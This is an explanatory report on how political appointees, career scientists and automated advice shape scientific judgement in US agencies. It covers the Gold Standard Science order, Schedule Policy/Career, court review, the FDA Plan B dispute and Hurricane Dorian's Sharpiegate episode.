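# Political appointees, expert staff and automated advice in government: how delegation to AI can shift scientific judgement

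## Who decides what the science says inside a government agency

Agencies that approve medicines, forecast storms or limit pollution employ scientists and answer to elected politicians. The scientists work out what the evidence shows and how certain it is, which this report calls scientific judgement. The politicians, or the people they appoint, decide what to do about it. These two jobs are hard to keep separate in practice, and software has recently made the line between them harder to see, because an official can now ask a program for a summary, forecast or draft that a colleague would once have produced.

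A political appointee is an official whom the elected leadership chooses and can normally remove. Career staff are civil servants whom an agency hires for competence and who stay when governments change. Most agency scientists are career staff. Automated advice is any classification, forecast, summary or draft that software produces and an official uses in a decision. The software itself holds no office, but the person who chooses the tool, writes the instruction and presents the result may be an appointee or a career employee.

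### Why leaders depend on experts they may not trust

An appointee who runs an agency for two or three years cannot read the toxicology for every chemical it regulates. She delegates to her staff because they know more than she does, which also makes it hard for her to check their work. When a scientist tells her that the evidence rules out an option, the scientist may be stating a fact about the evidence or a preference about policy, and she has trouble telling which. Staff can also influence her decision by leaving an option off the list or by working very slowly.

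The present US administration holds that this happens often. Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human-resources agency, wrote in February 2026 that there were "many clear examples" of employees who resist or deliberately delay the president's initiatives. FedScoop's *Roughly 50,000 could lose federal workforce protections under new OPM rule* reports the remark and adds that he offered no evidence for his suggestion that some officials also pursue their own policies. President Trump raised a different grievance in his June 2026 order, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, which says that barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believe they could remove a subordinate for serious misconduct, and only a quarter believe they could remove a serious underperformer. These figures measure supervisors' beliefs about how hard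 it is to fire people, not how often experts slant their advice.

A leader who distrusts her agency's expert staff has always been able to ask a consultant or a friendly professor for a second opinion. Automated advice is a much cheaper one. But a leader who can't check a toxicologist's work still can't judge whether the toxicology is right when it comes from software, even if she seems to depend less on her staff.

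### Three ways to overrule a toxicologist

An override is a decision by the leadership that departs from the staff's conclusion, whether or not the leadership admits it. There are very different kinds of override, and a hypothetical example helps to distinguish them.

Suppose 50,000 people work with a solvent at 10 parts per million (ppm) in the air. Agency toxicologists have found liver cancer in rats and have one study of exposed workers. They estimate that a working life at 10 ppm causes 4 extra cancers per 1,000 workers, or 200 in total. Nobody has measured the effect at lower levels, so the toxicologists must extrapolate from that one estimate. If harm is proportional to dose, a limit of 5 ppm would lead to 100 extra cancers and a limit of 2 ppm to 40. If the solvent is harmless up to a threshold of 5 ppm, neither limit would lead to any. The staff think proportional harm is more likely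 but report that the data do not rule out the threshold. They recommend a limit of 2 ppm, while the administrator, a political appointee, wants 5 ppm.

She can set the limit at 5 ppm by making a different **policy choice** on agreed evidence. She accepts the staff's figures and says publicly that sparing small workshops the expense is worth 60 more cancers than the stricter limit would allow. Many people will think her wrong, but toxicology cannot determine how much a workshop should spend to prevent a cancer, and she does not claim that it can.

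Or she can make a different **choice of assumptions** by adopting the threshold curve, under which the stricter limit brings no benefit. This is harder to judge because the choice is partly scientific and partly a matter of policy. Regulators who assume some harm at every dose do so in part out of caution, and an elected government may fairly have a view on how cautious to be. The choice is defensible if the staff agree that the data permit the curve, she gives her reason, and both sets of figures stay in the document. It would also help to know whether she would choose the same curve for a chemical where it led to a tighter limit.

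Or someone in her office can change the assessment's stated finding from "causes liver cancer in rats and probably in people" to "no clear evidence of harm to people at 5 ppm" without any new study, and leave the toxicologists' names on the cover.

The limit is 5 ppm in every version, so the workers' exposure is the same. An outsider can dispute a limit or a curve that was chosen openly, but she sees nothing to dispute in the edited sentence because she believes it is what the scientists concluded.

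### Political control and protected expertise

The democratic case for political control is that voters elect the president but not an agency's toxicologists. In the White House order, Trump describes the power to remove officials in policy roles for misconduct or poor performance as "essential to protecting democratic self-government by an elected President." This argument has considerable merit. If civil servants could veto any policy they disliked, unelected officials would control policy, and the solvent example shows that a technical default can contain a value judgement nobody voted on.

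Protecting expert staff is partly in the leader's own interest. Lawyers at the advocacy group Democracy Forward (2026), in a complaint they drafted for an association of environmental employees, argue that appointees need the experience and skills of career staff to carry out their policies. A scientist who may lose her job for an unwelcome answer also has a reason to give a welcome one, and an appointee who knows this learns little when she agrees. Max Stier, who heads the nonpartisan Partnership for Public Service, told FedScoop that the new employment rules could let an administration replace experts with supporters who do its bidding.

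These arguments conflict less than their proponents suppose. An election gives the administrator a strong claim to choose the limit and some claim to choose the curve. It doesn't entitle her to rewrite the finding, because voters need to know what she knew when she set the limit to hold her to account for it.

### What a language model can change

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that is trained on very large amounts of text and responds to written instructions. Since an executive order of September 2026, US federal agencies have labelled AI "super intelligence". The model produces its answer piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what came before. The result is usually sensible and often correct. Sometimes, though, the model presents a false statement or a non-existent source as real, in the same fluent prose as the rest of its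 answer. This is fabrication, which many people call hallucination. Giving the model documents or a search tool makes fabrication rarer but does not eliminate it.

The written instruction is the prompt, and a prompt can contain the criterion for a decision. In the solvent example, suppose an aide asks an LLM for one page on "proven harm to humans at current exposure levels". The LLM omits the rat studies because the request excluded them, and it reduces the worker study to a line about limited evidence. Every sentence on the page may be accurate, yet the administrator reads something close to the edited finding, though nobody edited anything and the aide may not have noticed the effect of the word "proven". A reviewer could catch this by reading the prompt, but not from the page alone.

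Two habits of readers make this worse. Automation bias is the tendency to follow machine advice despite contrary evidence from other sources. Selective adherence is the tendency to follow advice that fits one's existing beliefs and discount advice that doesn't. Experiments testing for both have had mixed results. The two habits call for different remedies because a poor tool would mislead an administrator with automation bias in any direction, while an administrator who adheres selectively would use even a good tool only to confirm the 5 ppm she started with.

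### Scientific integrity policies and the "Gold Standard" order

An agency's scientific integrity policy typically forbids officials to suppress or alter results, protects scientists who publish or dissent, and names someone to look into complaints. In January 2021, President Biden issued a memorandum telling agencies to strengthen these policies and put a senior career employee in charge of them. President Trump revoked the memorandum in his first days back in office, according to the American Educational Research Association's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on "Gold Standard Science"* (2025).

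President Trump issued Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 May 2025. Until agencies finish new policies, they must return to those in force on 19 January 2021, the day before Biden took office, except where those policies conflict with the order. Section 4 binds everyone who produces or uses scientific information. Employees must document uncertainties, weigh each study by its quality and relevance, be open about how likely their assumptions are, and keep what they tell the public consistent with the analysis. Agency heads must publish, as far as practicable, the data, models and source code behind influential findings. The order does not mention AI, but a program that generated such a finding would seem to fall under that duty. New integrity policies should also make room for dissenting views.

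Read literally, the order forbids the changed finding, but section 6 exempts the "non-scientific aspects" of decisions, so the administrator keeps her policy choice. The rule on assumptions is less clear. Employees should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions only where the law requires it or where they are otherwise pertinent to the agency's action. Trump did not define that phrase, so whether it covers the proportional curve for the solvent depends on who applies it.

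Under Section 7 of the order, each agency head designates a "senior appointee" to run the process for judging alleged violations. This must be a presidential appointee, someone acting as one, or a non-career member of the senior executive ranks. The senior appointee may correct the scientific information and refer the employee for discipline, and may consult scientists when setting up the process but does not have to. Unless another law provides otherwise, this process is the only route for such complaints within the executive branch, and nobody can enforce the order in court. A toxicologist who believes that one appointee altered her finding therefore takes her complaint to a process run by another appointee, and the same process handles any complaint from the administrator that she is too cautious.

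Supporters of the executive order emphasise its standards. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025) lists reproducibility, unbiased peer review and freedom from conflicts of interest among them. In *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*, Marlo Lewis of the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute welcomed the order as a direct answer to science's "reproducibility crisis". The order also opens with examples of past failures. In one, the National Marine Fisheries Service based a ruling that threatened Maine's lobster fishery on a worst-case projection for right whales that, according to the order, the agency believed was "very likely" wrong. The example is fair, and it counts against the view that only appointees bend assumptions, but a federal appeals court overturned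 the ruling under law that already existed.

*Trump's Executive Order Puts Science Under the Thumb of Politics* (Barbati-Dajches, 2025), published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, called the order a smoke screen for a political agenda. FABBS, a federation of behavioural-science societies, disputed the order's premise that confidence in scientists had fallen significantly over five years. Its *Executive Order 'Restoring Gold Standard Science'* (2025) cited Pew survey data showing that trust had begun to recover, though it was still below its level before the pandemic. Motive is hard to judge from outside, but the argument about section 7 is easier to settle because it doesn't depend on motive. Under that section, even an honest appointee with no training in toxicology would have the last word on whether a toxicologist had been too cautious.

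### Schedule Policy/Career

The second change could make it easier to fire the toxicologist if she refuses. Most career staff have a right to notice before dismissal and can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent body that reviews federal firings. Trump first tried to remove those rights from career staff in policy roles in October 2020, with an order known as Schedule F. Biden revoked the order in 2021, and Trump restored it under a new name in January 2025. The Office of Personnel Management published the final rule, *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), on 6 February. About 94% of the comments on the proposal opposed it, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026).

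Posts moved to Schedule Policy/Career remain career posts. The Office of Personnel Management's overview page, *Schedule Policy/Career*, describes them as jobs that agencies fill on merit, and OPM has promised that the rule permits neither political discrimination nor mass layoffs. But employees in these posts lose access to outside review. They cannot appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, and their own agency now hears their complaints of retaliation for whistleblowing, which they could previously take to the separate Office of Special Counsel. *The Fox is Now Guarding the Hen House* (2026), an opinion article in the National Law Review, points out that OPM's template assigns the decision on these complaints to the agency's general counsel, who may be a political appointee.

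Schedule Policy/Career could cover some government scientists. The statute refers to posts of a "policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating" character. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) notes that the administration reads this more broadly than its predecessors did, to include people "viewing, circulating, or otherwise working with" proposed regulations. A toxicologist who drafts the risk section of a rule could fit that description. AERA's *Trump Administration Issues Final Rule on "Schedule Policy/Career" Positions in Federal Government* (2026) warns that the schedule could extend to staff at research and statistical agencies.

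It is uncertain how many federal employees have been reclassified as at-will. OPM estimated 50,000. The June 2026 order moved roughly 8,000 positions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Unions condemn Trump order making federal workers 'at-will' employees* (2026). Wagner (2026), in *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency*, found that scant public documentation had frustrated attempts to identify those positions. More may follow, since by August the State Department was looking for further posts to convert (Heckman, 2026, *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers*).

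Public dockets up to the autumn of 2026 show no court ruling on whether the schedule is lawful. The most advanced case seems to be the one brought in Washington by the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower charity, and an association of federal employees and retirees. Their lawyers argue in Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026) that Congress wrote the exception for political appointees, not career staff. The government moved to dismiss in August, and both sides had filed their briefs by mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management*. The plaintiffs also asked the judge to let seven affected members testify under pseudonyms, which the government opposed. The environmental employees' suit in Maryland has moved more slowly, and the last docket entry in the Clearinghouse's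 *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Trump* dates from June.

Judges have been less tolerant of related measures. The administration has based some dismissals on the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution instead of following the civil service statutes. Judge Jesse Furman held in October that such firings violate civil service law and the separation of powers (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). In December, another judge allowed an immigration judge's challenge to a similar firing to proceed (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*). In September, a judge in Massachusetts told the government to stop, for now, asking job applicants how they would advance the president's policy goals (Brill, 2026, *Judge Bars 'Loyalty' Question From Fed.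 Worker Applications*). None of these decisions settles whether Schedule Policy/Career is lawful.

Political appointees also have fewer staff to overrule. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, counted more than 378,000 federal workers who had left by the end of 2025, and the Partnership for Public Service put the total at more than 467,000 by June 2026. Talking Points Memo's *House Dems Ready a Plan to Undo DOGE's Damage* (2026) reports both figures and puts the departures at nearly 20% of the workforce. The totals include people who would have retired anyway, and agencies kept hiring, so the net fall since 2024 must be smaller. They also don't show how many of those who left were scientists. In the solvent example, the loss of one toxicologist could be enough for the missing rat data to go unnoticed.

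### The duty to give reasons

Courts provide a check from outside the executive branch that is older than any of these orders. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside a final agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and judges have interpreted those words to require reasoned decision-making. An agency has to show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. In the leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Reagan administration had withdrawn a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court sent the decision back because the agency had never explained why it didn't simply require airbags. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Court added that an agency may change its policy without proving the new one better than the old, but must give a more detailed explanation if the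 new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings.

The administrator who openly picks 5 ppm has a fair chance in court if the chemical statute lets her weigh costs. If she picks the threshold curve, she must explain why and respond to her own toxicologists. The edited finding is the most vulnerable to legal challenge, provided the original is still in the record and the judges see it.

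The same duty applies to decisions about staff. In *NTEU v. Horner*, discussed by the Congressional Research Service, an appeals court rejected the Office of Personnel Management's move of certain jobs out of the competitive service because the office had not supported its claim that new examinations would cost too much. In June 2026, Judge Denise Caspar found it arbitrary and capricious for the Federal Labor Relations Authority to take certain cases away from its career employees (Wagner, 2026, *Judge halts Trump administration effort to exert political control over union elections*). In September, Judge Susan Illston ruled against a plan, opposed by FEMA's own supervisors, to halve the disaster agency's staff. She wrote that the number looked "as if pulled from thin air". Her ruling relied on protections introduced after Hurricane Katrina (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Federal judge rules Trump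 administration plan for 50% FEMA staffing cuts*).

The duty has a large gap, however, because it binds only agencies, and under current case law the president is not one. OPM used this gap in its final rule, under which the president himself moves posts into Schedule Policy/Career by executive order. The Congressional Research Service considers it an open question whether courts can review those transfers under the Act. Much of what agencies tell the public also escapes court review. A judge can review a final limit for a solvent if someone with a stake in it sues, but a press statement, a forecast or a one-page summary for the administrator will seldom come before a court.

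## The FDA and the Plan B contraceptive, 2003 to 2013

Plan B is a "morning-after pill", a high dose of a hormone found in ordinary birth control pills. A woman who takes it within 72 hours of unprotected sex can cut her risk of pregnancy by up to 89%, and it works best in the first 24 hours. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides how medicines may be sold in the United States, approved it as a prescription drug in 1999. Getting a prescription takes time, so in February 2001 a group of 66 organisations petitioned the FDA to let women buy Plan B without one. During the twelve-year dispute that followed, superiors overruled the FDA's scientists once under a Republican president and once under a Democrat, and the same judge found both outcomes unlawful.

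### The application and the vote

Under a narrow legal test, the FDA can allow a drug to be sold without a prescription if people can use it safely and effectively on their own by following the label. Women's Capital Corporation, which then owned Plan B, applied in April 2003 with two main studies. In one, researchers tested whether women understood the proposed label. In the other, the "actual use" study, researchers enrolled 585 women and girls and checked four weeks later how the participants had used the pills.

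Two offices in the FDA's drug centre reviewed the application, one specialising in reproductive drugs and the other in non-prescription drugs. When the directors of two such offices agree, they normally sign the decision themselves. Their superiors are, in ascending order, the director of the Office of New Drugs, the head of the drug centre, the FDA commissioner and the Secretary of Health and Human Services. The president appoints the last two. The Secretary has the ultimate power to approve a switch and delegates it downwards, and each superior can overrule the officials below, according to *Food and Drug Administration* (2005), a review of the case by GAO, Congress's auditor.

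The FDA also asked two committees of outside experts for advice. They met jointly on 16 December 2003 and voted 23 to 4 to recommend sale without prescription. They voted 27 to 1 that the results of the actual use study applied to the general population, including adolescents.

The FDA's scientists did not have full control over the choice of these experts. In his 2009 judgment in *Tummino v. Torti*, Judge Edward Korman described testimony that the commissioner's office had rejected qualified nominees for the reproductive health committee and supplied names of its own. The office called this a "balance of opinion". Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the Office of New Drugs, testified that many of the office's candidates were active in the anti-abortion movement and had little experience of clinical trials. The committees still backed the switch by a wide margin, although at least two of the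 members who doubted the data on adolescents seem to have been the commissioner's choices.

### The refusal of May 2004

On 15 January 2004, before most of the reviewers had finished their reviews, Steven Galson, the acting head of the drug centre, met them to pass on the view of the commissioner's office. According to the minutes, he said the office "recommended" refusal because it wanted more data on younger adolescents. The reviewers recalled that he also told them the decision would be made above their level. They replied that more data existed, and he agreed that they should collect it.

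They presented five further studies to the commissioner, Mark McClellan, on 18 February and recommended sale to all ages. McClellan doubted that the studies had "enough power", meaning enough participants to detect a difference between adults and adolescents. He told the staff to work with the manufacturer on a plan to limit sales by age.

The written reviews, however, generally favoured allowing non-prescription sales. Curtis Rosebraugh, a deputy director in the non-prescription division, wrote that he had more information for predicting how consumers would use Plan B than for any drug his colleagues had switched to non-prescription sale in recent memory. John Jenkins, who directed the Office of New Drugs, agreed on 22 April and recommended approval without an age limit. One reviewer was less sure and thought the FDA could approve the switch once it had resolved some concerns, including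 whether easy access might encourage risky sex among adolescents.

On 6 May, Galson signed a letter refusing the application. Florence Houn and Jonca Bull, the two office directors who would normally have signed it, disagreed with the decision and did not sign. Jenkins did not sign either. The Los Angeles Times' *FDA's Actions on Pill Faulted* reported that Houn and Bull had refused to sign. The FDA said nobody had asked them to, because everyone knew they disagreed, but one of the two told GAO that she had been offered the letter and had declined to sign it.

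Galson gave his reasons in a memorandum of the same date. Only 29 of the 585 people in the actual use study were between 14 and 16, and none was younger. He argued that he could not infer how younger adolescents would behave from data on older ones, because adolescents develop very fast and are much more impulsive at 12 than at 17. Some of his staff suspected that he objected to teenage sex. He replied in the memorandum that such judgements were beyond the scope of drug approval and that he had not considered them.

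His letter to the manufacturer was less candid than the memorandum, in which he wrote that he disagreed with the Office of New Drugs. In the letter he wrote that "we have completed our review" and "we have concluded" that the data were inadequate, so a reader would have assumed that the reviewers agreed. He acknowledged the committees' recommendation and added that some members, including the chair, had questioned whether the study applied to the general population, but he left out the 27 to 1 vote on that question.

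### What Congress's auditor found

Members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to investigate. Its staff read the reviews, minutes and internal emails, interviewed FDA officials and committee members, and compared the case with every other decision from 1994 to 2004 on whether to switch a drug from prescription to over-the-counter sale. They published their findings in November 2005.

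GAO found that the FDA had followed its general procedures but that four things were unusual. The officials who would normally sign had not signed, senior management had been more involved than in other switches, and witnesses disagreed about when management had made the decision. Galson also acknowledged to the auditors that nobody before him had cited adolescents' cognitive development to refuse a switch.

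The comparison covered 68 applications, including Plan B. Refusal was fairly common, since 14 applications received a refusal letter at some point, and the FDA later approved eight of those. But advisory committees had considered 23 of the applications, and Plan B was the only one the FDA refused after a favourable vote. The FDA departed from a committee's advice in one other case, when it approved the painkiller Aleve after the manufacturer had dealt with the committee's objections. The head of the drug centre signed only one of the 94 decision letters over the period, the one refusing Plan B.

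The dispute about timing is the most serious of the four, because a decision made before the reviews could not have rested on them. Jenkins and Kweder said that Galson and Janet Woodcock, another senior official, had told them around the turn of the year that the FDA would refuse Plan B, at the direction of the commissioner's office. Galson and Woodcock denied saying so. Galson told the auditors that he was "90 percent sure" in January but decided only in the last few weeks. On 2 May, four days before he signed, he emailed the FDA's head of paediatric therapeutics for help with wording on adolescents' cognitive development. She offered to find material on "why one cannot extrapolate decision making on safety issues". The FDA cited this exchange as evidence that he was still gathering information. He seems more likely to have been looking for support for a decision he had already made, though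 the expert seems to have agreed with him.

In its reply, the FDA argued that the head of the centre is responsible for every decision there and routinely takes part in controversial ones. It also denied that Galson's reasoning was new, since officials always consider how consumers will behave and the manufacturer's own study had included questions about condom use. The first point has some force, because in 1998 an earlier head approved thalidomide for leprosy over the objections of reviewers. The second is weaker, because GAO had called the reasoning new for a different reason. Galson had treated younger and older adolescents as too different in maturity for data on one group to apply to the other.

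The auditors did not examine contacts between the FDA and the rest of the government, so they could not say whether the White House was involved. McClellan did not give them an interview. In a written comment, he said that the decision came after he had left the FDA and that he had dealt with its staff in his usual way. Lester Crawford, who succeeded him as acting commissioner, said through a lawyer that he had agreed with Galson's decision without reading the staff's reviews.

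### Could the data support a conclusion about 14-year-olds?

Galson was right that the actual use study had little data on this age group. Reviewers pointed out that 82% of participants aged 16 or under took the second pill correctly, against 78% of those aged 17 or over. But these percentages represent only 18 of 22 and 36 of 46 participants, according to a footnote in GAO's report. With samples this small, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 16 percentage points worse for the younger group to 24 points better. The result provides no evidence that younger girls make more mistakes, but it doesn't rule out a moderately higher error rate.

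The five additional studies were much larger, with more than 11,000 participants, about 1,000 of them aged 16 or under. The largest study included at least 200 participants aged 13 to 15. Researchers had given the participants emergency contraception to keep at home. The reviewers concluded that easier access did not lead adolescents to have more partners, more unprotected sex or more sexually transmitted infections. Galson objected that some participants had received more instruction than a shopper would. The reviewers answered that in the two largest studies this instruction was only a summary of the leaflet in the packet. Jenkins conceded that none of the studies directly reproduced buying the drug in a shop, but he considered them relevant.

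These data support a fairly confident conclusion about girls of 15 and 16, a weaker one about girls of 13 and 14, and hardly any direct conclusion about the few younger users. The FDA would have had to extrapolate for the youngest group. It had often done this before, and in April 2002 its staff had turned down the manufacturer's proposal for studies with girls as young as 12 because they thought adult results would apply to them. The proposal concerned the prescription version, so the refusal doesn't settle the question, but it makes the later demand for such data look inconsistent.

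How much proof to demand also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Plan B has no known serious side effects, while pregnancy is riskier for a young adolescent than for an adult. Jenkins wrote that he could think of no age group in which preventing unplanned pregnancy and abortion mattered more. That is partly a value judgement, and he added it to a scientific conclusion he had already reached. Galson's demand for more data also involved a value judgement, because girls under 16 would lack easy access in the meantime. He did not discuss that consequence in his memorandum.

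The two men were also partly answering different questions. Jenkins thought an adolescent's immaturity affected her decision to have sex much more than her ability to take two pills twelve hours apart, and only her ability to take the pills was part of the legal test. The FDA's best reply was that a girl who relied on Plan B instead of condoms would be using it unsafely. That is a legitimate safety concern, but the reviewers had examined it in the additional studies and found no evidence for it.

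### Delay and the ruling of 2009

The new owner, Barr Pharmaceuticals, applied again in July 2004, this time to sell Plan B without a prescription to women of 16 and over. By January 2005 Galson was "comfortable with the science" for women of 17 and over and asked Jenkins to draft an approval. Crawford then took the decision away from Galson, and the reviews stopped for seven months. Two senators blocked Crawford's confirmation as commissioner until the Secretary of Health and Human Services promised action by September. Once confirmed, Crawford postponed the decision to consult the public on a possible new rule. Susan Wood, who ran the FDA's Office of Women's Health, resigned in protest on 31 August 2005.

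In 2006 the FDA denied the original petition and approved sale without a prescription to women aged 18 and over. Its scientists and senior officials had agreed that 17-year-olds could use the drug safely, but the commissioner argued that pharmacists could enforce an age limit of 18 more easily than one of 17.

The petitioners had sued in January 2005, and their lawyers questioned FDA officials under oath. The testimony covered what GAO had left out. Kweder testified that Woodcock had told her the White House was involved and that many of its constituents would be unhappy if Plan B went on open sale. Houn recalled Woodcock saying that refusal was the only way to appease the administration's constituents. Jenkins testified that Galson felt he had no choice and wasn't sure he could keep his job if he approved the drug, and Wood gave a similar account. Much of this is second-hand, and Galson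 and Woodcock had earlier denied announcing a refusal before the reviews were finished. But several witnesses gave similar accounts under oath, and Korman believed them.

On 23 March 2009, Korman held that the FDA's denial of the petition was arbitrary and capricious because the agency had not engaged in good-faith, reasoned decision-making. He wrote that the enforcement argument for the limit of 18 "lacks all credibility". According to the Center for Reproductive Rights' *Tummino v. von Eschenbach*, a page by the petitioners' lawyers, he gave the FDA 30 days to make Plan B available to 17-year-olds without prescription. He refused to order sale to all ages, reasoning that Congress had entrusted that decision to the FDA and that President Obama had just nominated new leaders who might be trusted to judge the evidence fairly.

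### Secretary Sebelius overrules the commissioner

The next application concerned Plan B One-Step, which contains the same total dose in one pill. This time the scientists and the commissioner agreed. In a statement on 7 December 2011, Commissioner Margaret Hamburg said she had reviewed the data herself and found "adequate and reasonable, well-supported, and science-based evidence" for sale without prescription to all females of child-bearing potential. She also announced that Kathleen Sebelius, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, disagreed and had ordered her to refuse the application.

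Sebelius explained her decision in a memorandum that day. She wrote that the manufacturer's studies did not cover every age at which girls could buy the drug. She noted that about 10% of girls reach puberty by the age of 11.1, and that the youngest differ from older adolescents in thinking and behaviour. President Obama defended her the next day, saying she could not be confident that a 10- or 11-year-old should be able to buy, "alongside bubble gum or batteries", a medicine that might do harm if misused. Five days after Sebelius's order, the FDA again denied the petition, which brought the matter back to Korman.

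In his judgment of 5 April 2013 in *Tummino v. Hamburg*, Judge Korman went through Sebelius's memorandum sentence by sentence. He pointed out that the studies lacked data on girls aged 11 to 13 because the FDA had told the manufacturer it did not have to enrol a minimum number of them. Sebelius had not identified any harm the pill would do to an 11-year-old, and she had given no reason for refusing girls of 13 to 16. When the FDA worries about young users of other drugs, it normally puts a warning on the label. In 2007 it approved the diet drug Alli for sale without prescription with a label restricting it to adults, although teenagers could buy it. Korman also calculated that there were fewer than 200,000 11-year-old girls of reproductive age in the country, and noted that under 3% of girls below 13 were sexually active. If that percentage holds for this group, Sebelius's concern applied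 to fewer than 6,000 girls.

The government's lawyers replied that the FDA had no settled policy of extrapolating from adults to children. They cited a study in which FDA scientists reviewed 166 products and found that the agency had extrapolated fully for 24, partly for 113 and not at all for 29. Korman answered that those figures concerned whether a drug works in children, which nobody disputed for Plan B. He was right about that, but the figures suggest that FDA officials usually wanted at least some data on children.

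Korman found that Sebelius's order had forced the FDA to depart from several of its established policies without explanation, which made the denial arbitrary and capricious. He also considered her motive "obviously political". The evidence for this was weaker than in 2009. He relied on a newspaper article, a medical journal's editorial and the absence of a sworn statement from Sebelius. But he would have ruled the same way without finding a political motive, because he considered her stated reasons inadequate.

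The judge struck down every restriction on the drug's sale, according to FDA Law Blog's *Federal Court Orders FDA to Approve OTC Emergency Contraception Without Restrictions* (2013). He also wrote that it was "hardly clear" that Sebelius had the power to issue the order, as quoted in JURIST's *Increased Access to Emergency Contraception in Tummino is Good Policy* (2013). Congress had given the FDA the main responsibility for drugs, and earlier secretaries had delegated their authority to the commissioner. His doubt is debatable, since a superior who delegates a power can often take it back. The government announced on 10 June 2013 that it would drop its appeal, and the FDA then lifted the restrictions on age and place of sale, according to Fisher's *Tummino v. Von Eschenbach* (2022).

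### The two overrides compared

Galson, under President Bush in 2004, and Sebelius, under President Obama in 2011, made almost the same argument. Both cited missing data on the youngest girls and those girls' immaturity, and both decisions also withheld the drug from older girls. They differed mainly in how they presented the decision.

In 2011 it was clear from the first day that Sebelius had overruled Hamburg. Hamburg's finding stood unaltered next to Sebelius's objection, so journalists, doctors and eventually a judge could compare the two. In 2004 Galson, the doctor who ran the drug centre, signed the refusal, which was presented as the outcome of a scientific review. He told the manufacturer that he would publicly acknowledge the disagreement with his reviewers, and their memoranda stayed on file, but outsiders could not see the part played by the commissioner's office and the White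 House. GAO took eighteen months to document the role of the commissioner's office, and the court's findings on the White House came almost five years after the refusal.

Sebelius was more open about who had made the decision than about why. She wrote that the data did not establish the case for unrestricted sale. She did not say that children should not buy contraceptives without an adult's knowledge, a view that many voters hold and that an elected government may reasonably consider. In the terms of the solvent example, her reasoning is closer to a choice of assumptions than to a declared policy choice, because she left the scientists' finding unchanged but demanded more proof than they did.

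The law partly explains this. An official who morally opposes selling a contraceptive to young girls cannot refuse approval for that reason, because the legal test concerns only safe and effective use. The official can refuse it for lack of data, and some data will always be missing, since no manufacturer tests a drug on people of every age. Jenkins acknowledged the moral objection in his 2004 memorandum but treated it as outside the test. A government that wanted to act on that objection openly would have had to ask Congress to change the law.

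## Hurricane Dorian and the weather service, 2019

The National Weather Service forecasts the weather for the United States through 122 local offices. It is part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a science agency in the Department of Commerce. In September 2019, NOAA publicly criticised one of the local offices for telling people in Alabama that Hurricane Dorian would miss them, although the forecast was correct. No policy depended on the criticism, which came five days after the office's message. The officials were arguing only about who had been right.

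### From the tweet to the altered map

On Sunday 1 September, Dorian was a category 5 hurricane approaching the Bahamas. At 10:51 a.m. Eastern time, President Trump tweeted that several states, including Alabama, "will most likely be hit (much) harder than anticipated". Twenty minutes later, the Weather Service's office in Birmingham, Alabama, tweeted that the state would "NOT see any impacts" from Dorian.

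This looked like a rebuke to the president, but the forecasters on duty testified that they had not seen his tweet. The Commerce Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found no evidence to contradict them (Gustafson, 2020, *Evaluation of NOAA’s September 6, 2019, Statement About Hurricane Dorian Forecasts*). Phone records showed that the office had taken six calls about Dorian that morning, four of them before the president tweeted.

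Around midday, Trump said at a briefing that Alabama could be in for "very strong winds". The director of the National Hurricane Center, which issues the official hurricane forecasts, tried to explain to him that the models had shifted towards the east coast. Neil Jacobs, the acting head of NOAA, was also there and later said the remark about Alabama had baffled him. Jacobs was a political appointee but also an atmospheric scientist. That afternoon, NOAA's press office told reporters that Dorian's path did not include Alabama. By the next day, NOAA's leaders knew that the Birmingham office had been responding to worried callers, not to the president.

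By 6 September, Trump had tweeted about Alabama eleven times. On 4 September he showed reporters an enlarged NOAA map from 29 August, on which someone had extended the storm's possible path into Alabama with a black marker. He said he didn't know how that had happened. Jacobs said the map had no such mark when NOAA left it at the White House. The press called the affair Sharpiegate, after a brand of marker pen. Later on 4 September, Trump tweeted a different map, dated 28 August, that showed storm tracks from many model runs. He claimed that almost all the models had Dorian hitting Alabama, but most of the tracks on the map did not enter the state.

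### What a plot of many tracks shows

A weather model calculates future weather from present conditions. Nobody can measure those conditions exactly, and small errors grow the further ahead the forecast goes. Forecasters therefore run the model many times from slightly different starting points, producing a set of runs called an ensemble. If 5 runs out of 50 show a storm reaching Alabama, the estimated chance is roughly 10%. Forecasters may adjust that figure if they know that the model tends to place storms too far west, or that its runs usually differ too little.

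A "spaghetti plot" draws the storm track from each model run as a line on one map, and often combines runs from several models. The more the lines spread out, the less predictable the path probably is. Each line marks only the centre of the storm, so the plot does not show how strong the winds are or how far they reach. It also gives a poor model's line the same weight as a good one's, so counting lines is a crude way to estimate a probability.

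An official can easily mislead people with such a plot without inventing anything. If three lines out of fifty cross Alabama and he wants to say that Alabama is in danger, he can point to those three. They are real model results, and the claim is misleading only because he leaves out the other 47. More runs make it more likely that at least one line goes where he wants it to. The map that Trump tweeted carried a note that the Hurricane Center's advisories superseded it. When a National Security Council staff member who briefed the president on the storm asked for spaghetti plots that day, Jacobs replied that NOAA doesn't produce them from its own output because they cause confusion.

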